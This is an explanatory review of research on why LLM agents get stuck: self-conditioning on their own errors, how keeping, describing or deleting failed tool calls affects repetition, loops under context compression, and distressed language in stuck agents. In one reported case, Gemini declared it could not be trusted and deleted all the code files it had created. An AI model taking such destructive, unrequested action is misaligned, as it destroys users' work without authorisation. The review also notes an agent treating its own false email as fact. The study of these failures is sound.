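Sinha and colleagues chose a task that needs neither planning nor outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn, it gets one word and has to add that word's number to a running total. If the first three words are "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31) and "cable" (−32), the correct answers are 88, 57 and 25. The model's earlier answers stay in the context, and in the main experiment it answers without writing out any reasoning.

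The scoring does not count inherited errors. An answer is correct if it is the right change from the model's previous answer, even if that answer was wrong. If a model wrongly writes 58 after "coach" and then writes 26 after "cable", the second answer still counts as correct.

Five of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this experiment almost never got the first turn wrong, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model with constant accuracy would do that badly only if it got about 5% of turns wrong. The first turn is a little easier because the total starts at zero, but accuracy kept falling in later turns too. The same models were almost perfect at looking up numbers or adding pairs of numbers when they did not have to keep a running total.

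The decline could come from the length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones in the same format, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If accuracy is lower than at turn 1 even after an entirely correct history, the length of the context is causing the drop. Any further drop as the share of wrong answers rises must come from the mistakes, because the length has not changed.

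Both effects appeared. When the history contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, and it fell steadily as the researchers planted more errors. They call the second effect self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes. Because they controlled the number of errors, task difficulty can't explain this effect, whereas it can explain differences between failed and successful coding runs.

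Larger models were much less affected by length. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still became less accurate as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the errors have this effect because language models learn largely by predicting the most likely continuation of a text. After a long list of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation, and larger models are better at picking up such patterns.

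*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) describes a similar tendency for agents to imitate their own earlier responses as if these were examples to follow. In identical situations, the imitation was stronger when the context was longer.

The effect of a model's own history also depends on the task and the instructions. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models with either their own previous replies or the correct ones in context. Averaged over all the prompts, the correct history did not clearly change how closely the next reply matched the real one. But under one overly detailed prompt, models given their own history fell into a pattern of bare acknowledgments, each of which made the next more likely. The correct history helped all nine models under that prompt.

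### Why thinking might protect a model

Sinha and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, so that the models wrote out their reasoning before each answer. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same however many errors the history contained, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The reasoning did not refer to those answers. All the words were still in the context, so the models could have added up the whole list again. This would be difficult without thinking. In a separate test that gave several words at once, very large models without thinking failed beyond six words, while GPT-5 with thinking could handle 2,176.

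There are two proposed explanations for the result. One is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a thinking model for correct answers, may make it less likely to continue whatever pattern it sees. The other is that the harness deleted the thinking from earlier turns, so the model worked on each new turn afresh.

Keeping the trained models' earlier thinking in the context, mistakes included, would help show whether their training or the deletion of that thinking protects them from self-conditioning. If they then became less accurate as the errors increased, the deletion must have been protecting them. The reverse test would delete the earlier reasoning of a model without this training. Sinha and colleagues tried this, but with no reasoning in their earlier turns, the models stopped writing any, even when instructed to. They then left the reasoning in the history of Gemma3 models and found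 that self-conditioning persisted. This result fits both explanations, since these models lacked the training and kept their old reasoning.

The answer matters for agents because many harnesses, including Codex, keep earlier reasoning in context, which can improve results. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b compute a checksum in 196 tool calls, carrying exact values from one call to the next. On one provider's servers, with its reasoning kept, the model got the right result in 21 of the 34 runs that produced one. Another 71 runs there, some of them aborted development runs, produced no result. The success rate fell sharply when the harness removed the reasoning, and the model failed even when the same words appeared in its visible messages. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found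 a smaller benefit from keeping the reasoning, about 2–5% on a benchmark of multi-turn tool use. Neither study planted mistakes in the reasoning, so it remains unclear whether keeping wrong reasoning would bring self-conditioning back.

An experiment in *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) suggests that an agent's history affects its actions almost entirely through its reasoning. Researchers wrote pairs of histories that differed in whether a file was locked, then swapped the reasoning that two small Qwen models had produced for each. When the reasoning stayed the same, changing the history altered whether the agent moved the file in at most two of more than 100 pairs. An agent can therefore ignore an old mistake if it works out the current state correctly, but it will probably act on the mistake if its reasoning adopts it.

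Reasoning models pick up mistakes from their context. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models problems with one or two wrong solutions and told them to check each solution first. Accuracy on competition mathematics typically dropped by 10–20%. On one set of problems, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18% when it saw one wrong solution. GPT-5 fell only from 89% to 88% on the same set, but it lost about six points on two others. These sets had 10 to 21 problems, so small differences mean little. Even when told that the solution was wrong, most models still did worse than they did without it.

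Thinking may have failed here because a complete wrong solution contains an argument the model can follow, while a wrong total in Sinha's task is only a number. The solutions also came from other models. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that models explicitly reject the same wrong claim more often when it appears to come from someone else, so an agent's own wrong reasoning could influence it more. However, models in that study often reached the right answer without mentioning the error.

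Long contexts may also weaken the protection. According to *Reasoning Shift* (2026), irrelevant text makes reasoning models think more briefly and check their work less. The researchers added artificial text to single problems and did not test agents.

### Checking and forgetting

Sinha and colleagues asked models to verify the previous total, and recalculate it if necessary, before adding the next number. Gemma3 models that wrote out their reasoning did better at first, but the checks used so much context that the models ran out sooner and then failed more sharply. The thinking Qwen3 models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

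A sliding window, which shows the model only its most recent turns, worked better. Gemma3 12B could continue for longer with shorter windows. But this task suits a sliding window unusually well, because it requires nothing from earlier turns except the latest total.

Mittal found the opposite. Each doubling of a task's length cut the odds of success by about a third when the models had the full history, and by about half when the history was shortened. Mittal attributes this to the models losing earlier reasoning they still needed. A coding agent has a similar problem when its shortened history omits a detail it needs from a file it read thirty steps earlier.

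### A wrong value that stays wrong

A mistake in the context can also do harm without causing another mistake. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (October 2026), Serval had Qwen3-8B process 400 records with thinking turned off. For each record, the model wrote a running count, the record's code and the sum of two numbers, or flagged the code if it had appeared before. Its own answers stayed in the context. The count was correct at all 8,000 steps across 20 runs.

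Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, and the count failed in all 20 runs. This affected the sums much less, if at all. In another test, after about 100 steps, Serval changed one of the model's own counts to a number 10 too high. The model continued from the false number in all 20 runs and never corrected it. When each later message began with the true count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

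A model that reads an incorrect 111 in its context and then writes 112, 113 and 114 is adding one correctly each time. All its answers are wrong, but by Sinha's scoring it makes no new mistakes, so this is not self-conditioning in the strict sense. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did something similar in Vending-Bench when it treated its own email about closing the business as proof that the business had closed.

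Repeating the true count prevented failures even when irrelevant text kept appearing. Over 200 steps with such text, the count failed in 15 of 20 runs without reminders. It failed in none when the true count appeared just before each record, but in 19 when neutral words of the same length replaced it. A single reminder after the first mistake was much less reliable, keeping only 4 of 15 runs correct to the end. Serval had the true count available, but a harness would need a trustworthy source for it.

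Serval also made a small check on self-conditioning. The model's errors in recognizing repeated codes rose from about 0.2% of steps in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second. The rate also rose among steps with no earlier mistake of any kind, so self-conditioning can't be the only cause, though this comparison included just five second-half errors on each of the two machines used. In the second half, the model also had more codes to remember, over longer distances, which could account for the rise.

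### When the environment answers back

In the running-sum task, the model gets no feedback when an answer is wrong, whereas an agent often gets an error message. To see whether self-conditioning matters in more realistic work, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that failures resembled self-conditioning in about 48% of cases in ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation), 33% in WebShop (shopping on a simulated website) and 20% in GAIA (questions for a general assistant).

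These figures are weak evidence because the researchers only looked for annotations that described an agent repeating earlier mistakes until the run failed. They did not change any histories or compare the failures with successful runs. One category they included, an agent noticing a failure and blaming the wrong cause, sounds more like the start of a fix loop than a growing tendency to make mistakes.

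Earlier mistakes may help an agent when the context also shows how it recovered from them. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error later recovered from 76.0% of errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of errors of a different type. Part of this gap may be because some types of error are easy to fix even without an earlier recovery.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test with current models in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They point out that earlier work showed self-conditioning only in tasks without an environment. They stopped agents partway through a planning task, edited the history, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from exactly the same state. In all 319 cases, the earlier agent had entered a wrong value in a grid.

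With the original history, the models got 50% of the next few values right. When the researchers edited the history to show the agent entering the correct value, but left the wrong one in the grid, accuracy fell to 44%. With a truthful note that identified the mistake and gave the right value, accuracy was 66%, compared with 51% for a note without any information. Most of this gain was on the value that the note supplied, so it doesn't show that the models became more careful in general.

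Correcting the history helps in the running-sum task because nothing exists outside the text, but in the grid it hid a mistake that still needed fixing. The same problem appeared in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, where the researchers varied whether a database change had taken place and whether the agent saw a success or failure message. When the change had not taken place, showing a success message instead of a failure message lowered the share of completed tasks from 45% to 28%. When the change had taken place, the success message raised the share from 38% to 49%.

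Each grid case centered on one selected mistake made by a different model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a long series of an agent's own mistakes makes it more error-prone. Testing that would require inserting different numbers of mistakes into long runs by current reasoning models while keeping the environment's state the same.

Past mistakes can also cause failures through the files an agent has changed. In *ChainSWE* (2026), coding agents tried to fix several bugs in a row in the same repository. Of 663 failures on the second or third bug, 318 (48%) disappeared when the repository contained the official fixes for the earlier bugs instead of the agent's own. Giving the agent its earlier conversation rarely helped.

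### Slips and wrong diagnoses

Self-conditioning concerns slips in carrying out a plan the model already has. It could explain why an agent types more wrong file names after a series of failed commands. It does not explain why the agent with the failing price test believes the server is slow, or why it never looks up the port. In the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the decisive error often came too early for the context to have held many mistakes. Visible signs of failure typically appeared about ten steps after the error, so for a while the agent had little evidence in its history that anything was wrong.

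Cheng and colleagues' results are closer to a fix loop. They used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24, because a program can compare the structure of two solutions. Models that had seen a wrong solution wrote new ones that resembled it more than the solutions they wrote without seeing it. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers to mathematics problems, its accuracy declined from round to round, while taking the most common of several independent answers improved accuracy. An agent that replaces a longer wait with more retries may likewise be writing a new patch with the structure of the old one. Whether a record of one specific failed action stops the agent from repeating it is a separate question.

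Simple imitation best fits the o3-mini run in Vending-Bench, in which the agent kept writing that it was waiting instead of calling the tool. Similarly, the models in Sinha's experiment stopped reasoning once their earlier turns contained no reasoning. But o3-mini is a reasoning model, so if imitation caused the repetition, reasoning did not prevent it.

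## Whether a record of a failed action prevents its repetition

A harness normally leaves a failed command in the context, on the assumption that an agent that sees the failure won't repeat the command. Two studies from 2026 tested this assumption and seem to contradict each other. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan found that recording a failed action made small models more likely to write it again. Chen and colleagues found that a somewhat larger model repeated its last call about 15 times as often when they deleted the record of that call.

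### Corrective gain

Gumaan measures the effect of a record by comparing the same model at the same point in a run, with and without it. Let *P*(*a* | *C*) be the probability that the model writes action *a* after reading context *C*, and let *F* be the same context with the failed action and its error message added at the end. The corrective gain is

*G* = ln *P*(*a* | *C*) − ln *P*(*a* | *F*)

A positive gain means the record made the action less likely, as the harness's designers intended, and a negative gain means it made the action more likely. Gain is measured in nats, and a change of one nat multiplies or divides the action's probability by about 2.7.

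The record does two things at once. It puts the exact words of the action into the context, and it states that the action failed. To separate these effects, Gumaan built a third context, *N*, in which a neutral reply such as "Call recorded" replaces the error message. The change then splits into two terms:

copying term = ln *P*(*a* | *N*) − ln *P*(*a* | *C*)

meaning term = ln *P*(*a* | *F*) − ln *P*(*a* | *N*)

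The copying term and the meaning term add up to −*G*. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of writing a certain command before trying it, a 20% chance after a neutral reply, and a 10% chance after an error. The copying term is ln 20, or 3.0 nats. The meaning term is −0.7, because the error halves the chance relative to a neutral reply. The gain *G* is therefore −2.3. The error has some effect, but the model is still ten times as likely to write the command as it was at the start.

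If the meaning term were causing the repetition, clearer error messages or a better model should help, but if the copying term is the cause, the harness has to change or remove the recorded text itself.

### Planted mistakes in six small models

Gumaan tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, all small enough to run on a laptop. Most of the tests ran in ToolShed, a simulated office with 12 tools for files, contacts, calendars and messages. Gumaan created each mistake by putting one error into a correct call, such as writing "find_contacts" instead of "find_contact" or giving a date as "September 19, 2026" where the tool expects 2026-09-19, so every model faced the same mistakes rather than its own. The three smallest models also took a program-repair test, in which the failed action was a short Python function with one planted bug and the error came from the real Python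 interpreter.

The gain was negative for every model in both tests, and on at least 90% of the individual tool calls. Gumaan compared the failed call with three alternatives, the correct call and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of the probability among these four rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. In the smallest model the share rose from 0.14 to 0.88, but in Llama-3.2-1B it rose only from 0.01 to 0.25.

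Gumaan also checked what the models would have written under greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. After the failure, they would have reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before it. Two of the six models never did so, so a large change in probability doesn't always change the next action.

In the tool-call test, the copying term accounted for 83% of the effect. The error message made the failed call slightly more likely, perhaps because explaining the error requires mentioning the tool and its arguments again. In program repair, the error message made the models less likely to repeat the faulty code, but this effect was much smaller than the copying term.

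Copying also made the correct call more likely, because it usually shares most of its words with the failed call. But the correct call's log probability rose by only 4.3 nats on average, compared with 17.4 for the failed call.

The 17.4-nat rise also indicates how unusual these mistakes were. It multiplies a probability by about 35 million, and no probability can exceed 1, so the planted calls must typically have started below one in 35 million. The starting share of 0.06 does not reveal this because it compares the failed call with only three alternatives. Gumaan's main test therefore measures what happens when the context contains a mistake that the model would almost never have made on its own.

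### Why models copy from their context

Language models tend to repeat text even without a task or an error. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) fed a model with 750 million parameters the same sentence up to 100 times. After "I love oranges. I love", a model gives "oranges" a higher probability than it does after "I love" alone. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the words, and further copies raised it more until it leveled off, so repetition reinforces itself. The effect appeared even with strings of random words, but it was strongest for sentences to which the model already gave a high probability.

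Induction heads seem to be part of the reason an agent repeats a failed action despite having a record of it. An attention head is a small component of a model that looks back at earlier tokens and passes information from them forward. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes heads that search for an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely to come next. If an agent has already written a command once and begins to write it again, these heads make it more likely to finish the same way. Models probably also use them to learn from examples in a prompt, so developers can't simply remove them.

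In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) switched off induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Switching off as few as three of the model's 1,024 heads nearly destroyed its ability to recognize simple letter patterns, and switching off more led to broken output. Switching off certain neurons in the middle layers reduced repetition with much less damage.

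The link between induction heads and stuck agents is plausible but indirect. Olsson and colleagues showed by experiment that the heads matter in small models, but their evidence for large models was mostly correlational. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that repetition has two separate mechanisms, only one of which resembles learning from examples. Gumaan inferred copying from the models' probabilities and did not look for the components responsible.

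### What Gumaan tried as a remedy

Gumaan next varied how the harness reported the failure, mostly using two of the six models. A shorter error message had no measurable effect on the chance of repetition, nor did a longer one that named the correct argument or an instruction not to repeat failed calls.

Adding more copies of the failed call did raise the chance of repetition. The increase was 0.7 nats when the error message quoted the call, as Python's error messages often do, 3.3 nats when the same call failed twice, and 4.0 nats when it failed three times. Most of the increase came from the second failure, which fits the leveling-off that Xu and colleagues found.

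The most effective change was for the harness to replace the call's exact words with a short description, such as a note that attempt 1 had failed because an argument was badly formatted. This removed 76% of the effect in the tool-call test. In program repair it reversed the effect, and the record made the faulty code less likely. A note that attempt 1 had failed, with no reason given, worked at least as well as the full description. The benefit evidently came from removing the exact words, not from the explanation, although an agent still needs an explanation to find the right call.

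These tests measured probabilities at fixed points. To see what happens when a model acts freely and makes its own mistakes, Gumaan let Qwen2.5-0.5B attempt 24 office tasks of up to six steps each, with greedy decoding. In two of the setups, the harness also blocked failed calls. If the model had written all but the last token of a failed call, the harness prevented it from choosing that token.

| What the harness did with a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failure | Runs that ended in a loop |
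|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Kept both, added "do not repeat" | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replaced the call with a description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Deleted the failed attempt | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Kept both, blocked failed calls | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Used a description and blocked failed calls | 33% | 7% | 4% |

Deleting the failed attempt was by far the worst option. It restored the exact context in which the model had made the mistake, and under greedy decoding the same context always produces the same action. The 80% repeat rate is close to the highest possible. In a six-step run with one successful call and five identical failures, four of the five failures (80%) are repeats.

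The instruction not to repeat calls did not clearly reduce repetition, since the drop from 31% to 24% could easily be chance. But the model solved 14 of the 24 tasks with the instruction and 10 without it. The instruction may have made the model more careful in general, but Gumaan offers no firm explanation.

Blocking failed calls reduced repetition sharply without increasing the number of solved tasks. In one task that suggests why, the model had to convert 88 kilometers to miles and save the result in a file, but it wrote the number in a form that the tool rejected. It sent the same call five times without blocking, whereas with blocking it kept the faulty part and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. Gumaan's count treats these as new calls, so the 8% in the table understates how often the model repeated a mistake. This task was chosen because it had the most repeats,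 so it isn't typical.

The description didn't help in this run either, and the model again sent the same call five times. Across all 24 tasks, the description seemed to reduce repetition from 31% to 16%, but that difference could be chance.

None of the measures aimed directly at repetition raised the success rate. The model had other problems that these measures could not fix. In 18% of its actions, for example, it wrote ordinary prose, such as an announcement that it had canceled a meeting, instead of a tool call.

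### Deleting the record of a call the agent chose

Chen and colleagues took 300 points from Qwen3-8B's own runs on the programming puzzles in CodeGym, each just after the harness had compressed the history. They made two versions of each context, one that kept the most recent completed call and its result and one that left them out. The model then chose its next action eight times from each version. It repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it.

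They chose the 300 points before running the test, so the result doesn't depend on picking moments when the agent was about to loop. In a second test they did pick such moments, using 150 points at which the agent had gone on to repeat a call. This let them follow the chance of writing the same call over the course of a run:

- Before the agent had run the call for the first time, it wrote it in 73.7% of samples.
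- Just after running it, the agent wrote it again in 4.9%.
- At the later point where the loop had actually begun, the rate was 16.5%.
- With the record deleted at that later point, it was 53.3%.

A record therefore prevents repetition very well at first and less well later. Some of the increase from 4.9% to 16.5% comes from choosing only points where the agent had looped, but a record may plausibly also lose influence as more text accumulates after it.

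In a similar test at 150 other points where the agent had looped, a one-line statement of the call and its result reduced repetition almost as much as the full record. The agent repeated the call in 43.3% of samples without any record, 17.6% with the one-line statement and 15.3% with the full record. When the context included only the result, with no mention that the agent had run anything, the rate was 18.9%. In Gumaan's test, by contrast, the exact words of the call accounted for nearly all the difference in repetition.

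A note seems to prevent repetition largely because it includes the call's result. When the note recorded only that the agent had proposed the call, the agent wrote the call as often as it did without the note. When the note also included the result, the rate fell from about 74% to 29%.

The agent was also more likely to repeat a call when repeating it made sense. Chen and colleagues tested 80 points where the same call had earlier returned something different, so trying it again was reasonable. With the full record present, the agent repeated the call in 51.7% of samples at these points, compared with 16.5% at the points where it had looped.

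### Loops under compression

If a missing record leads an agent to repeat itself, context compression should cause loops, because it replaces old records with a summary. Qwen3-8B looped at least once in 29.0% of runs with its full history, in 57.3% when the harness summarized the history at 4,096 tokens, and in 64.7% when it did so at 2,048. These limits are much smaller than those of current agents, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a modern coding agent loops after compression.

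The 29.0% is roughly consistent with a 3.3% chance of repeating the last call. A run with the full history lasted about 12 steps, and a 3.3% chance at each step would produce at least one repeat in about a third of runs. The comparison is only approximate because the agent can repeat any earlier call, not just the last one, but it shows that a record can prevent most repeats and still leave many runs with a loop.

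Chen and colleagues tried to reduce looping by adding one of three records to the agent's summary: a trace of every call, warnings about past actions, or a ledger of actions already tried. The agent looped in 52.0%, 54.0% and 62.7% of runs respectively, so none of the records helped much and the ledger may have made looping more common. Each version was tested only once on 300 tasks, which is too little to rank them reliably.

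The failure of these lists is odd, given how well a one-line statement worked in the other test. The lists may have added little because the ordinary summary already had instructions to keep past actions and results. The one-line statement may also have been easier to use because it concerned a single call, whereas an agent has to find the relevant entry in a long list by itself. Chen and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

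Compression is only one cause of loops. In 25.2% of the compressed runs, the agent repeated a call whose exact text was still in its context. In another 32.1%, it repeated only calls that the harness had summarized. The first figure is close to the 29.0% for agents with the full history, so compression seems to add repeats of summarized calls to the loops that happen without it.

Larger models looped more under compression too. A direct comparison of all runs with the compressed ones would exaggerate this, because the harness compresses only long runs, and long runs have more loops anyway. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared each Gemini model on the same tasks with and without compression:

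| Model | Tasks compared | Loop rate, full history | Loop rate, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 191 | 40.8% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 226 | 46.5% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 139 | 33.1% | 61.9% |

Each model had only one run per setting, so the small difference for Flash-Lite is uncertain. Lists of past actions didn't help Flash-Lite either. Of five compression methods tried on it, the one that kept a structured trace of actions had the highest loop rate, at 64.4%.

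### How both results can be true

The two studies started from very different actions. Gumaan planted calls that the models would almost never have written, so the probability of those calls could rise a great deal but could hardly fall. Chen and colleagues used calls that the agent had just chosen. At the points where the agent later looped, its chance of writing the call was already 73.7% before it had run it, so the probability had little room to rise.

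*Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026), a follow-up to Gumaan's study, supports this explanation. It concludes that a record pulls the probability of a failed move toward a level set by the move's presence in the context, regardless of how likely the move was before. If that level were 10%, a planted move with a one-in-a-million chance would become far more likely, while a move with a 70% chance would become much less likely. This could happen even if the copying and the warning were equally strong in both cases.

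In both studies, the record helped when the model had chosen the failed action itself. In Gumaan's free runs, Qwen2.5-0.5B made its own mistakes and repeated them much less often when the harness kept the record (31%) than when the harness deleted it (80%).

The follow-up found that for moves a model strongly prefers, the exact record reduced repetition more than a description did. Gumaan had expected the exact record to do the most harm for mistakes the model already found plausible. That seemed reasonable, because a plausible action needs only a small push to become the most likely one. According to the follow-up, a description protects the model from copying a mistake it wouldn't otherwise make, but is less effective than the exact record against a mistake the model is inclined to make. The follow-up tested games, so its findings may not carry over to tool calls.

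Chen and colleagues' test is closer to a stuck agent's situation, because stuck agents mostly repeat actions they chose themselves. Planted mistakes better represent errors that enter the context from outside, for example when an agent takes over another model's run. They may also resemble slips, such as a mistyped file name that the agent would not normally write.

Both studies imply that an agent in an unchanged context will tend to repeat the same action. Under greedy decoding this is certain. Gumaan suggests that sampling, in which the model picks each token at random according to its probability, would supply some variation. This variation can be small. Chen and colleagues used sampling, and at the points where the agent later looped, it still wrote the same call about three times out of four when its context contained no sign that the call had already been run. A harness that deletes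 a failed attempt should therefore put something in its place, and a short note of what happened may be enough.

The studies also differ in whether the recorded calls had succeeded, and neither isolates the effect of this. Chen and colleagues recorded completed calls, many of which had given the agent the information it wanted, so it had little reason to make them again. An agent whose price test fails with "connection refused" still has to get the test to pass, and the error message contains no hint of a better command. The 3.3% may therefore be too optimistic for failed actions. Gumaan's free runs are the closest test of that situation. The agent repeated itself in 31% of its failed calls in those runs, but they involved only one very small model and 24 tasks.

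A record of a failed action also does little to stop a fix loop, because the agent can avoid repeating the failed patch and still write a different one based on the same wrong diagnosis. In both studies, this would count as an improvement.

### What remains untested in larger models

The effect Gumaan measured was weaker in larger models. Within the SmolLM2 family, the failed call's probability rose by 23.9 nats in the 135-million-parameter model, 18.6 in the 360-million model and 13.9 in the 1.7-billion model. The larger models copied less, but they did not make better use of the error message. A line fitted to all six models puts the effect at zero at about 38 billion parameters. Gumaan warns against relying on this figure, because leaving out a single model can move it as low as 20 billion or as high as 79 billion.

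Other evidence suggests that larger models copy earlier choices less often. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Gemma2 models choose among ten buttons with different average rewards. The context showed earlier choices in which one button appeared many times. The model with 2 billion parameters picked that button 96% of the time, even when its reward was low, while the model with 27 billion did so 14% of the time.

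The larger model had a different weakness. It settled early on the best button it had tried so far, and with 20 buttons, it had tried only 45% of them after 50 turns. This is not a fix loop, because the chosen button gave some reward, but an agent that stops exploring too early could get stuck on a wrong diagnosis without copying anything.

None of these studies measured corrective gain in a model near the current frontier. The copying term may keep shrinking as models get larger, or the meaning term may eventually outweigh it. Truthful failure messages helped current models in Pakhomov and colleagues' experiment, so these models may use such messages well, but the experiment counted completed tasks rather than repeated actions.

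It is also unclear how reasoning affects repetition. Gumaan instructed the models to reply with only a single tool call, so they could not first write out why the last attempt had failed. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, reasoning of this kind protected models from the influence of wrong sums in their context. It might also keep them from copying a failed command, or they might copy their earlier reasoning along with the command.

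Chen and colleagues report their record-removal test only for Qwen3-8B. Repeating it with stronger models would be easy, since it only requires sampling the next action several times from two versions of the same context. A more informative test would use failed repairs that the agent chose itself, and compare the effects of keeping the exact record, replacing it with a description, and removing it. It would also need to count new patches based on the old diagnosis.

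## Panic and despair in the text of stuck agents

Failed commands pile up in a stuck agent's context, along with the agent's comments on them. Some of these comments sound distressed. The vending-machine agents wrote despairing messages about businesses that had supposedly failed, and coding agents have called themselves failures and disgraces.

Suppose the agent with the failing price test writes, after its fifth patch, that it is useless and has let everyone down. This sentence could be a by-product of the failures, in which case the agent would write the same sixth patch without it. It could be a warning sign, if agents that write such sentences tend to do worse afterwards. Or it could help cause further failures, in which case the agent would do better if someone removed the sentence or changed the internal activity behind it.

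As with repeated repairs, a hard task could produce both the despairing text and the bad patches, so only experiments that change the text or the model can show whether one causes the other. These experiments can't show whether a model feels anything.

### Gemini's self-reproach and panic

In the summer of 2025, users of Google's Gemini posted screenshots of coding sessions that ended with the model berating itself. PC Gamer describes one in which Gemini was "cautiously optimistic" about fixing a bug but failed repeatedly. It called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species and eventually all possible and impossible universes, then wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times. On August 7, Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, called this "an annoying infinite looping bug" and said the company was working on a fix. According to Windows Central, a Google DeepMind spokesperson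 said the company had already made some updates while it worked on a permanent solution.

Kilpatrick's description fits the end of that message well. Xu and colleagues found that repetition reinforces itself even in strings of random words, so distress isn't needed to explain the 86 copies. Self-reinforcing repetition doesn't explain how the self-reproach began. In a June case reported in Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself a 'failure'* (2025), Gemini wrote that it had made too many mistakes to be trusted and then deleted all the code files it had created. The deletion is consistent with the statement, but a screenshot can't show whether the statement led to it.

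*Gemini 2.5* (Comanici, Bieber and colleagues, 2025), Google's technical report on the model, describes a similar pattern in an agent that played the video game Pokémon Blue, in which the model "simulates" panic. When the agent's team was low on health, its reasoning repeatedly returned to the need to heal the team or escape from the dungeon. Its reasoning also became noticeably worse. For example, it entirely stopped using its pathfinder tool, a second copy of Gemini that planned routes across the map. This happened often enough that viewers of the livestream noticed it.

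This suggests that such language is a warning sign, but the evidence is weak. Google judged the decline by eye and gives no counts. The emergency could also have caused both the repetitive text and the worse play, since an agent that is about to lose its team has more to deal with. A fairer comparison would be with equally serious emergencies in which the agent didn't write this way.

The agent could also get stuck without panicking. Once the context had grown well beyond 100,000 tokens, it tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans, though Comanici and colleagues call this observation anecdotal. At several points, the agent also spent many hours looking for a special tea to give to a thirsty guard, but the tea exists only in later remakes of the game. Comanici and colleagues explain that false information, such as the belief that the tea was available, can get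 into the agent's goals and summaries and take a long time to undo. They don't mention panic in the search for the tea.

*PokeLLMon* (2024), an earlier study of Pokémon battles, uses "panic" to describe how an agent facing a powerful opponent switched Pokémon turn after turn to avoid the fight. The agent did this more when it wrote out its reasoning before acting. An agent's written reasoning can therefore make its actions worse, although this comparison doesn't show that emotional wording was the cause.

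### Frustration in Gemma under repeated rejection

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, elicited distressed language from models by rejecting their answers. They gave nine models tasks such as impossible number puzzles, factual questions and ordinary user requests, then replied that the answer was wrong, whatever it was. Another model rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10, where 5 means strong negative emotion and 10 means an incoherent breakdown.

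Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B scored 5 or higher in more than 70% of eight-turn conversations. Its average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. Gemini models also scored high, but without the incoherent breakdowns. Every model from other developers reached 5 in less than 1% of cases. The highest-scoring replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5 contained little more than an occasional "ugh".

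*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) later confirmed that the rejections cause this language. The study compared conversations with Gemma that included rejections to matched ones that had the same tasks and number of turns but didn't frustrate the model. After four rejections on ordinary requests, the average score was 4.6, versus 0.3 in the matched conversations.

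Soligo and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants to find out where the tendency comes from. They cut off some of Gemma's frustrated replies early, while the wording was still neutral, and had each model continue them. Gemma's continuations became highly frustrated 2% of the time before assistant training and 6% afterwards. The assistant versions of two other models, Qwen and OLMo, had a rate of 0%. All three models had shown similar levels of frustration before this training, so Gemma's training seems to have increased a tendency that the others' training reduced.

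The researchers then retrained Gemma to favor calm replies over frustrated ones, using 280 pairs of replies to number puzzles. The share of replies scoring 5 or higher fell from 35% to 0.3% across all the tests, including those without puzzles. Scores on mathematics, science and reasoning benchmarks didn't fall. Training Gemma just to imitate calm replies did not work, and telling it to stay calm worked only partly.

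Two results suggest that the retraining did more than teach Gemma to hide its frustration. Changing only the layers closest to the output had little effect, whereas changing six layers near the middle worked nearly as well as changing all of them. Measurements of the retrained model's internal activity also showed less negative emotion, even when it was reading highly frustrated text.

This intervention shows that developers can largely remove distressed language without making a model less capable on standard benchmarks. We can't conclude from it that the language had been making Gemma's work worse, because the benchmarks don't put the model through a series of rejections first.

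### The desperation representation in Claude

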